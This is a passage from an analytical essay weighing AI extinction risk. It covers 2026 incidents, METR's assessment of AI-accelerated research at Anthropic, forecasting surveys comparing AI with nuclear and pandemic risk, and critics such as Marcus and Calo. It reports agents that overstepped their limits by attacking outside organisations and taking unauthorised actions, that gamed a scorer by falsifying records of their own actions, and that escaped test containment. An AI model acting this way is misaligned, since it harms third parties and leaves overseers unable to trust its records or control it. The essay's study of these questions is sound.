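Any claim about the agents' motives is an inference. METR bases its inference largely on the reasoning that the models write out as they work, which may not accurately reflect what drives their behaviour. But agents did write that the attack was outside their assigned task and then joined it anyway, so simple confusion is an unlikely explanation.

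The agents also did a lot of research on how to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. The agents were trying to get past a check they imagined the scorer would make, and apparently not to deceive OpenAI's staff. But people who supervise agents rely on the same kind of record, so this is probably the most worrying detail in the report for anyone who hopes to catch a dangerous system early.

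The damage was modest. The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and the company said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested links to security benchmarks.

METR's message count and rough number of agents are fairly reliable, but its account of what the agents were trying to do is less so. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents they called often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. The investigators also said they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, although they stood by their conclusions.

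OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". One of the investigators suggested in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the breach might be the last such warning the world gets.

### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Cross, in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (2026), counted five known cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which agents had reached the systems of outside organisations.

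Cross also cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 percent). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during security evaluations. Some of these reports may overlap, so adding them up could count the same incident twice. The British figure is more useful than a tally because it is a rate, but it comes from tests of hacking ability and cannot be applied to an agent that books flights.

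In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. His complaint alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. No court has tested the allegations, and IBTimes UK points out that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Incident counts also depend heavily on what is included. If the complaint is right, the gap between 27 and 80 suggests that outsiders relying on company disclosures had seen about a third of the cases.

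The complaint's account of 20 September bears most directly on containment. An agent in a training run allegedly got out and reached an outside chatbot, even though OpenAI had by then introduced what it called security hardening. According to the complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. Reaching a chatbot is a trivial harm, and the episode is mainly evidence that OpenAI had become better at detecting escapes than at responding to them.

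### Help for people who mean harm

In all these cases the agents acted without a human attacker. The best direct evidence on the misuse of AI in biology is a randomized trial in a wet laboratory, where people handle real cells and chemicals. Researchers set 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

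This is somewhat reassuring. A novice with a very knowledgeable assistant still has to keep cells alive and pipette accurately, and the trial fits the view that such skill is a bigger obstacle than a lack of information. But the two groups were small and nearly equal in size, so 5.2 and 6.6 percent come to only about four and five people. Even if AI had doubled the number of successes from five to ten, the usual statistical test would not have distinguished that from chance. The trial shows that a 2025 chatbot did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would matter a great deal if many people tried.

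The trial is also out of date, because models change every few months, and it tested only novices. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said it had foiled several efforts by scientists whose research could potentially have led to biological weapons. This is the company's own account, and much legitimate research could also potentially lead to such weapons. But if the account is accurate, the users of most concern already had the laboratory skills that the novices lacked, so the trial is a poor guide to the risk from such users.

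Developers also publish judgements about whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological or cyber danger, the level of ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. The company writes the threshold, chooses most of the tests and interprets the results, so readers can't easily tell whether a finding reflects caution or the company's convenience. For a third kind of threshold, on AI's contribution to AI research, outsiders have been able to check a company's judgement against its internal data.

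### AI that speeds up AI research

Faster research matters here because the usual scenario for losing control of AI involves an intelligence explosion, which recursive self-improvement (RSI) would drive. Anthropic has set itself a warning line for this. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the line, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

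METR spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to internal test scores and interviews with staff. The report appeared on 5 November. Its central estimate is that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores.

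METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. If so, AI alone had made progress roughly 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on how one divides the credit. That is just short of Anthropic's threshold, and the true figure could easily be above it.

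METR attached many caveats. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and gains on them may overstate improvement at messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed differs from a whole company's. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

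The largest problem is that readers can't check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons may well be true, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

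In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared Anthropic's August claim with the internal evidence. It agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It also thought that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration overall.

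Five days later Anthropic changed its position in a filing for its stock-market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, in the technical document for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, the company had said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true, since one judgement concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is heading. The episode is a small reason for caution about self-reported thresholds of every kind. If the company erred in the case that outsiders could examine, it was by being too reassuring, though one case is not enough to establish a pattern.

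METR returned to the subject on 20 November with tests of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when very advanced AI will arrive, moved its predictions five months earlier and cited METR's findings as its biggest new piece of evidence. Its co-founder Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

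METR's findings do not by themselves show that an intelligence explosion has begun. A single doubling of speed could also be a one-off gain from good coding tools. In an explosion, each improvement in the models would make the next one come sooner, and a year of data is very little evidence for judging whether that is happening. METR reported seeing no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed during the assessment. It also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions.

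### The sceptical reading

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, is not persuaded that any of this leads to extinction by 2030. In September 2026, when the Hugging Face breach was already public, he wrote that he did not believe machines were trying to take over the world or would do so soon. He also said that superintelligent machines did not exist yet, though he presumed they eventually would. His main complaint is that he has never seen anyone who fears extinction explain with care how a machine with both the motive and the intelligence would kill every human. He thinks they know very little about how wars work, even though they are imagining a war between people and machines. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he found its account of the killing weak and unconvincing.

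This is a good objection to a dated forecast. Nothing that happened in 2026 fills the gap, and a few years is a short time for machines to acquire the physical means. The objection is less effective against the 2023 statement, which sets no date, especially as Marcus expects superintelligence eventually. The lack of an account of how people would lose is also weaker evidence than he suggests. A novice can't say how a chess champion will beat him, but he can be fairly sure he will lose. The analogy is limited because chess players start with the same pieces, while a machine without factories or soldiers would start at a disadvantage.

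Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was blunter, telling Broad and Metz, "We are very far away." He compared the threat of an AI escaping a laboratory and killing millions with that of a virus doing the same, and said "it is no contest. The worry is the virus."

The historical record supports Etzioni, since viruses have killed millions of people and the agents that escaped in 2026 killed nobody. But his comparison has two weaknesses. It concerns millions of deaths, while the 2023 statement is about extinction, and it treats viruses and AI as separate dangers, which they would not be if AI helped someone make a pathogen.

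Other sceptics object to how people interpret the evidence. Zack Korman, a founder of an AI security company, was at Oxford when much of the present fear of AI took shape there. He told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers "interpret all events in light of this story", which they had been telling for more than a decade. Someone who expected rogue machines in 2014 will see the first one in the Hugging Face breach. Korman's point is fair, but it also applies to sceptics, who will see only a badly secured test. The breach supports one view over the other only if that view made it more likely. Worried researchers had long predicted that agents would escape while trying to cheat, and sceptics mostly had not. But one would also expect such an escape if companies gave capable tools impossible tasks and contained them poorly.

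A lot supports that second description, the engineering reading. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at the three companies involved one outside contractor, so they look more like one weakness found several times than independent discoveries that AI can't be contained. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach mainly involved an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. California's lawsuit mentions lost control, but it rests on the ordinary claim that a company tested a product carelessly.

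Better engineering would probably have prevented most of these incidents. The engineering faults explain how the agents got out, but not fully why they tried. Weak containment does not by itself make software attack another company, and the investigators found agents persisting for days in something they had noted was out of scope. That persistence may also be a fault, produced by training that rewards passing a test by any means, in which case the remedy is to change the training. METR has called for investigations that would settle this by examining whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Until then, it is reasonable to call the problem an engineering fault, but that offers little reassurance because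 nobody knows whether the engineers can fix it.

### The missing steps to extinction

The incidents are evidence mainly for the early steps toward loss of control. The systems pursued a goal in ways their developers had not intended. They sought out information and allies and tried to hide what they had done, because this helped them achieve the goal. Before 2026, such behavior was largely a prediction. But the goal was a passing score on one test, and METR's main findings describe no plan to survive after the test or to gather power for later use. METR wants investigators to examine, among other questions, whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

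Nobody has yet demonstrated the later steps. AI speeds up research at one company but has not taken it over. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor, though it may be able to in the near future. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on his essay, quotes the passage. The published accounts do not describe any agent that successfully resisted being switched off. Broad and Metz observe that companies can still shut a rogue system down. That has been true so far, although the shutdown has sometimes come two hours late.

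All of the known incidents took place only on computers, and the agents relied on electricity and hardware that people kept running. The world has reached none of the checkpoints that Lajoie and Sridhar described, such as an automated economy that can do without people. But their list did not include an escape from a test, which was the kind of warning that came first. The list may therefore be more useful for judging how close extinction is than for deciding how early to start worrying.

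The evidence on misuse also has gaps. The trial did not show that AI helps novices with lab work. Even if AI does help trained scientists, nobody has shown that they could overcome the obstacles that keep a plague from killing everyone. A breach at a software company has almost no bearing on the separate risk that humans slowly lose power.

Specialists who look at the same facts still disagree about how close AI is to being able to cause human extinction. Business Today, summarising an analysis by MIT Technology Review, reported that one contributor saw no realistic pathway from AI's present abilities to the death of everyone. Another was more cautious, because some developments once dismissed as speculation had since become more plausible.

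Calo's premise concerned both hostile intent and containment. Nobody has found hostile intent, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been pursuing only a better score. The breach still did harm, which suggests that hostility was the wrong thing to look for. No system has defeated "our every effort" at containment, which is a high standard. But a reader of the essay in 2023 would have concluded that even a serious escape was hard to imagine, and agents from three companies have since got out of their tests.

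Nobody has demonstrated a path from today's AI to human extinction. Calo can still use this weaker premise against anyone who claims to know that extinction is coming. It gives less support to his suspicion of the signers, because real events, and the missing steps that companies are spending heavily to complete, could now worry someone who has no other motive.

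## Estimates of the three risks compared

Every published estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is a judgement rather than a calculation from past cases, and the same is largely true for nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The 2023 statement gave no numbers, but several groups have collected estimates, which allow a rough test of whether AI belongs alongside the two older dangers.

Toby Ord published the best-known early estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI with the wrong goals, 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He meant these as orders of magnitude and warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. They are also only one person's estimates. His definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent dictatorship, which AI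 could perhaps sustain but a nuclear war could not, and this probably helps to put AI at the top.

Most of the later figures come from two organisations. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and now runs a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, most recently in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. All the figures below except Ord's are medians. A dash means the source gives no separate figure for that danger.

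| Who and when | Period | Outcome | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Next 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | To 2100 | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | Same | 2.13% | 0.8% | 4% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
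| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | Same | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | No limit | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | 10% | – | – |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | To 2100 | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | 5% | – | – |
| LEAP superforecasters, May–June 2026 | To 2100 | Same | 2.4% | – | – |

AI ranks highest in every source that estimates the risk of extinction or existential catastrophe from all three dangers. Ord thought AI a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, and both tournament groups put the risk of extinction from AI at about five times that from nuclear war. For a catastrophe that most people survive, the order varies by source.

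### The forecasting tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were experts and half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. In the table, the experts' figure for each danger comes from specialists in that danger.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a design in four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and after that mixed teams in which the two groups had to address each other's arguments. Each team wrote up the best case for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones, and in the last stage participants read another team's work. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and for explanations that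 made other people's forecasts more accurate.

In 2022 the organisers could not check forecasts about 2100, so for the distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would answer. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but as much about each other's views as about the future.

The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament was designed in the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine into agreed numbers. After months of argument, however, the experts' estimate of extinction risk was still eight times the superforecasters' for AI and a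 hundred times theirs for engineered pandemics.

The two groups also ranked the dangers differently. According to the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023), superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while experts thought an AI catastrophe was 1.5 times as likely as a nuclear one. Both groups put the risk from natural disasters other than disease at less than 0.1%.

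Either group may be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the arguments. People often become specialists in a danger because it already frightens them. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions a year or two ahead, where assuming that things will go on much as before is usually right. That assumption might fail for a new technology over 78 years.

The institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned side began at a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance that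 AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the concerned side saw a 40 percent chance. Severe harm included large falls in population and widespread misery as well as extinction. So the two sides seem to disagree partly about when AI would do harm, and the sceptics' low estimate for 2100 doesn't mean they think it is harmless.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been resolved. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to AI advances that then happened, and experts had given 24.6 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a reference page with a machine-written summary. If that is right, AI progress surprised both groups, and superforecasters more. But these averages include only advances that happened, which favors anyone who expected a lot of progress. The questions were also about AI capabilities, and someone can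 badly misjudge those and still be right that AI won't kill a tenth of humanity. I would give the superforecasters' AI figures somewhat less weight, but I would not fully adopt the experts' figures.

### Counting expected deaths

Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths puts the tournament's answers on one scale. With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe by the tournament's definition kills at least 800 million. The experts' 12 percent for AI then comes to 96 million expected deaths (0.12 × 800 million). Extinction kills practically everyone, so their 3 percent comes to 240 million (0.03 × 8 billion). The other medians give the following, in millions:

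| | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 96 | 17 | 240 | 30 |
| Engineered pandemic | 24 | 6.4 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Nuclear war | 64 | 32 | 44 | 5.9 |

The experts rank AI first for both catastrophe and extinction, with nuclear war second for catastrophe and pandemics second for extinction. The superforecasters rank nuclear war first for catastrophe, with nearly twice the expected deaths of AI, but they rank AI first for extinction by a factor of five.

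The columns can't be added together, because every extinction is also a catastrophe. Subtracting the superforecasters' extinction figure from their catastrophe figure leaves roughly 1.75 percent for an AI catastrophe with survivors and 3.93 percent for a nuclear one, though this is approximate because medians don't subtract exactly. If such a catastrophe kills 800 million people, the total expected deaths are about 44 million for AI and 37 million for nuclear war. If it kills 1.2 billion, they are about 51 million for AI and 53 million for nuclear war. The higher toll is plausible, since in the famine models over 5 billion people are left without food after the largest nuclear war.

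On the superforecasters' numbers, then, AI and nuclear war are about equally bad, and a modest change in one assumption decides which is worse. This holds only if all deaths count equally and nothing else counts. If the generations that extinction would prevent also matter, the extinction columns deserve more weight, and AI has the highest estimates there in both groups.

### The survey of AI researchers

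AI Impacts surveyed a larger group than the tournament's few specialists. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 responses (10 percent) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes them in detail, in Hungarian.

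The most cited question asked respondents for the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

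Headlines often shorten this to a 10 percent chance of extinction, but the question also covers a future in which people survive without holding any power. A researcher who thought extinction impossible could therefore honestly answer 10 percent. The main question also has no time limit, so the result can't be compared directly with the tournament's figures for 2100. Still, the survey shows that at least half of the researchers who replied thought the chance of a disaster on this scale was well above negligible, and most of them were not the executives or campaigners who dominate the public argument.

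### The forecasts of 2026

The newest figures come from LEAP's ninth round, which closed on 10 June 2026. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the experts' median probability that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity was 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The superforecasters gave 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 percent for the same years.

The superforecasters' figure for 2100 has hardly changed since the tournament, while the experts' has fallen from 12 percent to 5. LEAP is a different panel, so the whole fall could be due to a change in who answered rather than to experts becoming less worried.

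Estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on how fast it improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2 percent. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the estimate is 10 percent. The estimates for 2030 are lower but proportionally further apart, at 0.08 percent and 1 percent.

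The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, which is the closest the new data come to a comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. Assuming rapid progress, the experts put that chance at 15 percent by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30 percent.

Those shares depend on what people count as an AI catastrophe. Some panellists thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others treated the older routes as separate and gave AI a smaller share. A plague designed with an AI system's help could be counted as an AI catastrophe or as a pandemic, which raises the double-counting problem again.

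The estimates depend even more on the size of the disaster than on the speed of progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 percent. Since the superforecasters gave a higher figure than the experts here, their lower figures for enormous disasters don't come from a general belief that AI will be safe.

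All these answers predate the July breach of Hugging Face and METR's report on faster research at Anthropic, and some prominent people have become much more alarmed since. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. The magazine says fears of a disaster that soon are unusual even among people who worry about AI professionally. Nobody can say how far the wider group's views have moved until a panel answers the same questions again.

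### How much weight the numbers can bear

Forecasters have no past AI disasters from which to estimate a rate, whereas those who study nuclear war can at least count false alarms and crises. None of the three dangers has ever caused human extinction, so estimates of that risk rest on arguments like the five-step chain towards loss of control. If people disagree about the probability of each step, they will get very different answers when they multiply the probabilities together, so the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent is about what one would expect.

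Wording also affects the estimates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave very different dates for two events that sound nearly the same. The median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect all occupations to become automatable until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a gap of more than 69 years between similar questions in earlier data as a sign of how strongly framing affects expert surveys.

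Answers about extinction seem steadier. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that four versions of the question in 2023 gave similar results, with a median of 5 percent for all but one, which gave 10. That version asked about disaster from people's inability to control AI, which can't be more likely than disaster from AI of any kind. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result suggests that naming a specific danger makes it feel more likely. In the same survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

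Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made the broader complaint that a question framed around extinction promotes the idea it is meant to measure. The complaint has some merit. When another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 percent named existential risk, as Portfolio notes. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster 10 percent likely and still worry more about something else. But a reader who saw only one survey would get a very different picture of the profession from a reader who saw only the other.

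Even careful reports can misstate a forecast. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled a rapid-progress scenario, and the average expert answered 23 percent. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the report first presented this figure as the probability that the scenario would happen, and the institute corrected it after a critic pointed out the difference.

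Estimates also depend on who replies, and the clearest example of this self-selection is the audience at a public event at Harvard. Its members gave a median between 40 and 60 percent on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, compared with a median of 5 percent from researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend, along with changes in the wording and the two years between the surveys.

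Surveys of researchers have a milder form of the same problem. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) emailed 8,000 experts, offering each a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, and 120 agreed to take part. AI Impacts did better, with a response rate of 10 percent. Grace points out that 95 percent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few people left when they saw the extinction questions. But this doesn't rule out bias from the nine in ten who never started. Worried researchers might be keener to answer, or might be too busy. The 2024 sample probably also had too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on.

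The figure of 10 percent deserves some suspicion simply because it turns up so often, with a different meaning each time:

- Ord used it for existential catastrophe within a century.
- The median AI researcher gave it for extinction or a comparable loss of power at any time.
- LEAP's experts gave it for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, if AI progress is rapid.
- Geoffrey Hinton gave it for AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the same danger at more than 10 percent in Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).
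- More than 270 experts gave it for over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years without further safeguards, in the study behind MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

These estimates of 10 percent can't all express the same belief. Ten percent is a convenient way of saying "unlikely, but I'm serious", and people may have picked it up from each other. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of putting the survey question to 241 language models. The models learned from what people had written, so their answer measures at most how common the number has become. Other individual estimates are far higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites about 50 percent, with no time frame, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google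 DeepMind. It also cites a reported 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

Some critics conclude that governments should ignore such numbers. Arvind Narayanan, one of the three who had questioned the statement's urgency, argued in 2024 with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor that a probability can guide policy if it comes from past cases or from a well-understood mechanism, as it does for asteroids. In their view, estimates of extinction from AI have neither basis and are only guesses made to look precise. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, citing an article in WIRED, reports an objection from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI. She says that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need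 rigorous evaluation.

Critics are right that the estimates are too imprecise for fine calculations. A difference between medians of 3 percent and 1 percent doesn't justify moving money from vaccines to AI safety. But a government that refuses to use any estimate must still decide how much to spend, and it will then rely on an unstated guess. The same objection applies to many claims about extinction from nuclear war or engineered germs, so it can't by itself justify acting on those two risks while setting AI aside.

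### Price's argument for a low bar

Another answer to the critics is that a danger can deserve attention even if its probability is low and uncertain. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, put this as a rule of risk management in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023): the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

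Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large set of past launches to count either. Price concludes that experts' rough judgements are often the only material available, and that people who refuse to use them still have to make a decision.

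From this rule, Price argues that people who want to set aside the danger from AI need a far stronger case than people who want to look into it. Likewise, a hospital would rather examine many healthy people than send home one who is having a heart attack, because missing the heart attack is so much worse. As a crude upper bound on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate in commercial aviation, very roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. The comparison is loose, because one risk is per flight and the other is per century. Still, even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate for extinction from AI is about 1 in 260, a risk nobody would accept from an airline.

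Price recognizes that if his rule counts tiny probabilities whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can demand anything by inventing a terrible enough threat. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over his wallet. Price replies that the claimed chances of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny", and that one should rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern.

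That reply depends on the estimates the critics distrust. If the 10 percent figures mostly reflect convention and self-selection, their size can't show that this isn't a Pascal's mugging. The tournament helps him, because the superforecasters were sceptical of the experts and still didn't give a tiny probability. But they were judging an event without precedent, so their record on ordinary questions only partly supports their estimate.

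The hospital example also works because an unnecessary examination does little harm. In a criminal trial, which Price also mentions, a false alarm puts an innocent person in prison, so the burden of proof is reversed. Research into AI safety resembles the examination, but stopping AI development would be closer to the prison sentence because of the benefits it would sacrifice. A low standard of evidence is therefore enough to justify investigation and precautions that do little harm, but a measure that sacrifices a lot needs evidence that it would reduce the risk by enough to justify the loss.

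The rule also doesn't rank the dangers. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war meet the same standard, and mirror bacteria may too. Price's argument supports the weaker reading of the 2023 statement, that AI belongs on the list of global priorities. Where AI ranks on that list still has to be judged from the estimates, despite their faults.

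## Ryan Calo's argument that the warning serves its authors

Ryan Calo is a law professor at the University of Washington who specialises in AI. In a short 2023 opinion piece for Undark, he brought together most of the ways a warning of extinction might benefit the people who give it. He asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", meaning why people who build and profit from AI were leading the call to fear it.

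By 2017, six years before the 2023 statement, Calo already thought that talk of an AI apocalypse could draw effort away from nearer problems. At that time, some sceptics objected that the most famous people voicing the fear mostly did not work on AI. By 2023 many of the most famous people voicing it did work on AI, and sceptics objected to that as well.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the essay runs roughly like this:

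1. The risk of extinction from AI is low, because no obvious path leads from the models of 2023 to one that forms a hostile intent or defeats every attempt to contain it.
2. Warning of extinction costs AI companies much less than repairing the harm that AI already does.
3. The warning advertises AI, since a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful.
4. The warning supports the case for outrunning China and for light rules at home.
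5. Money and attention are finite, so what goes to a speculative danger is lost to present harms.
6. Therefore, making extinction a priority benefits people in the industry and harms society.

Calo's list of present harms includes errors, bias, surveillance, lost jobs, wider inequality and growing use of energy and raw materials. Reducing these harms means spending money and hiring staff, which shareholders dislike. He noted that the market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off many of the people who worked on privacy, security and ethics. He expected action against extinction to be far cheaper, consisting of vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to sympathetic computer science labs.

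That was a reasonable guess in 2023, since the statement committed its signers to nothing in particular. But the warning costs companies little only as long as the response to it is symbolic. If governments delayed or banned a product because of it, a company could lose more money than it would spend on any ethics team. A reader who commented under the essay raised the related objection that holding back AI development would also reduce the other harms on Calo's list, so the two aims need not compete.

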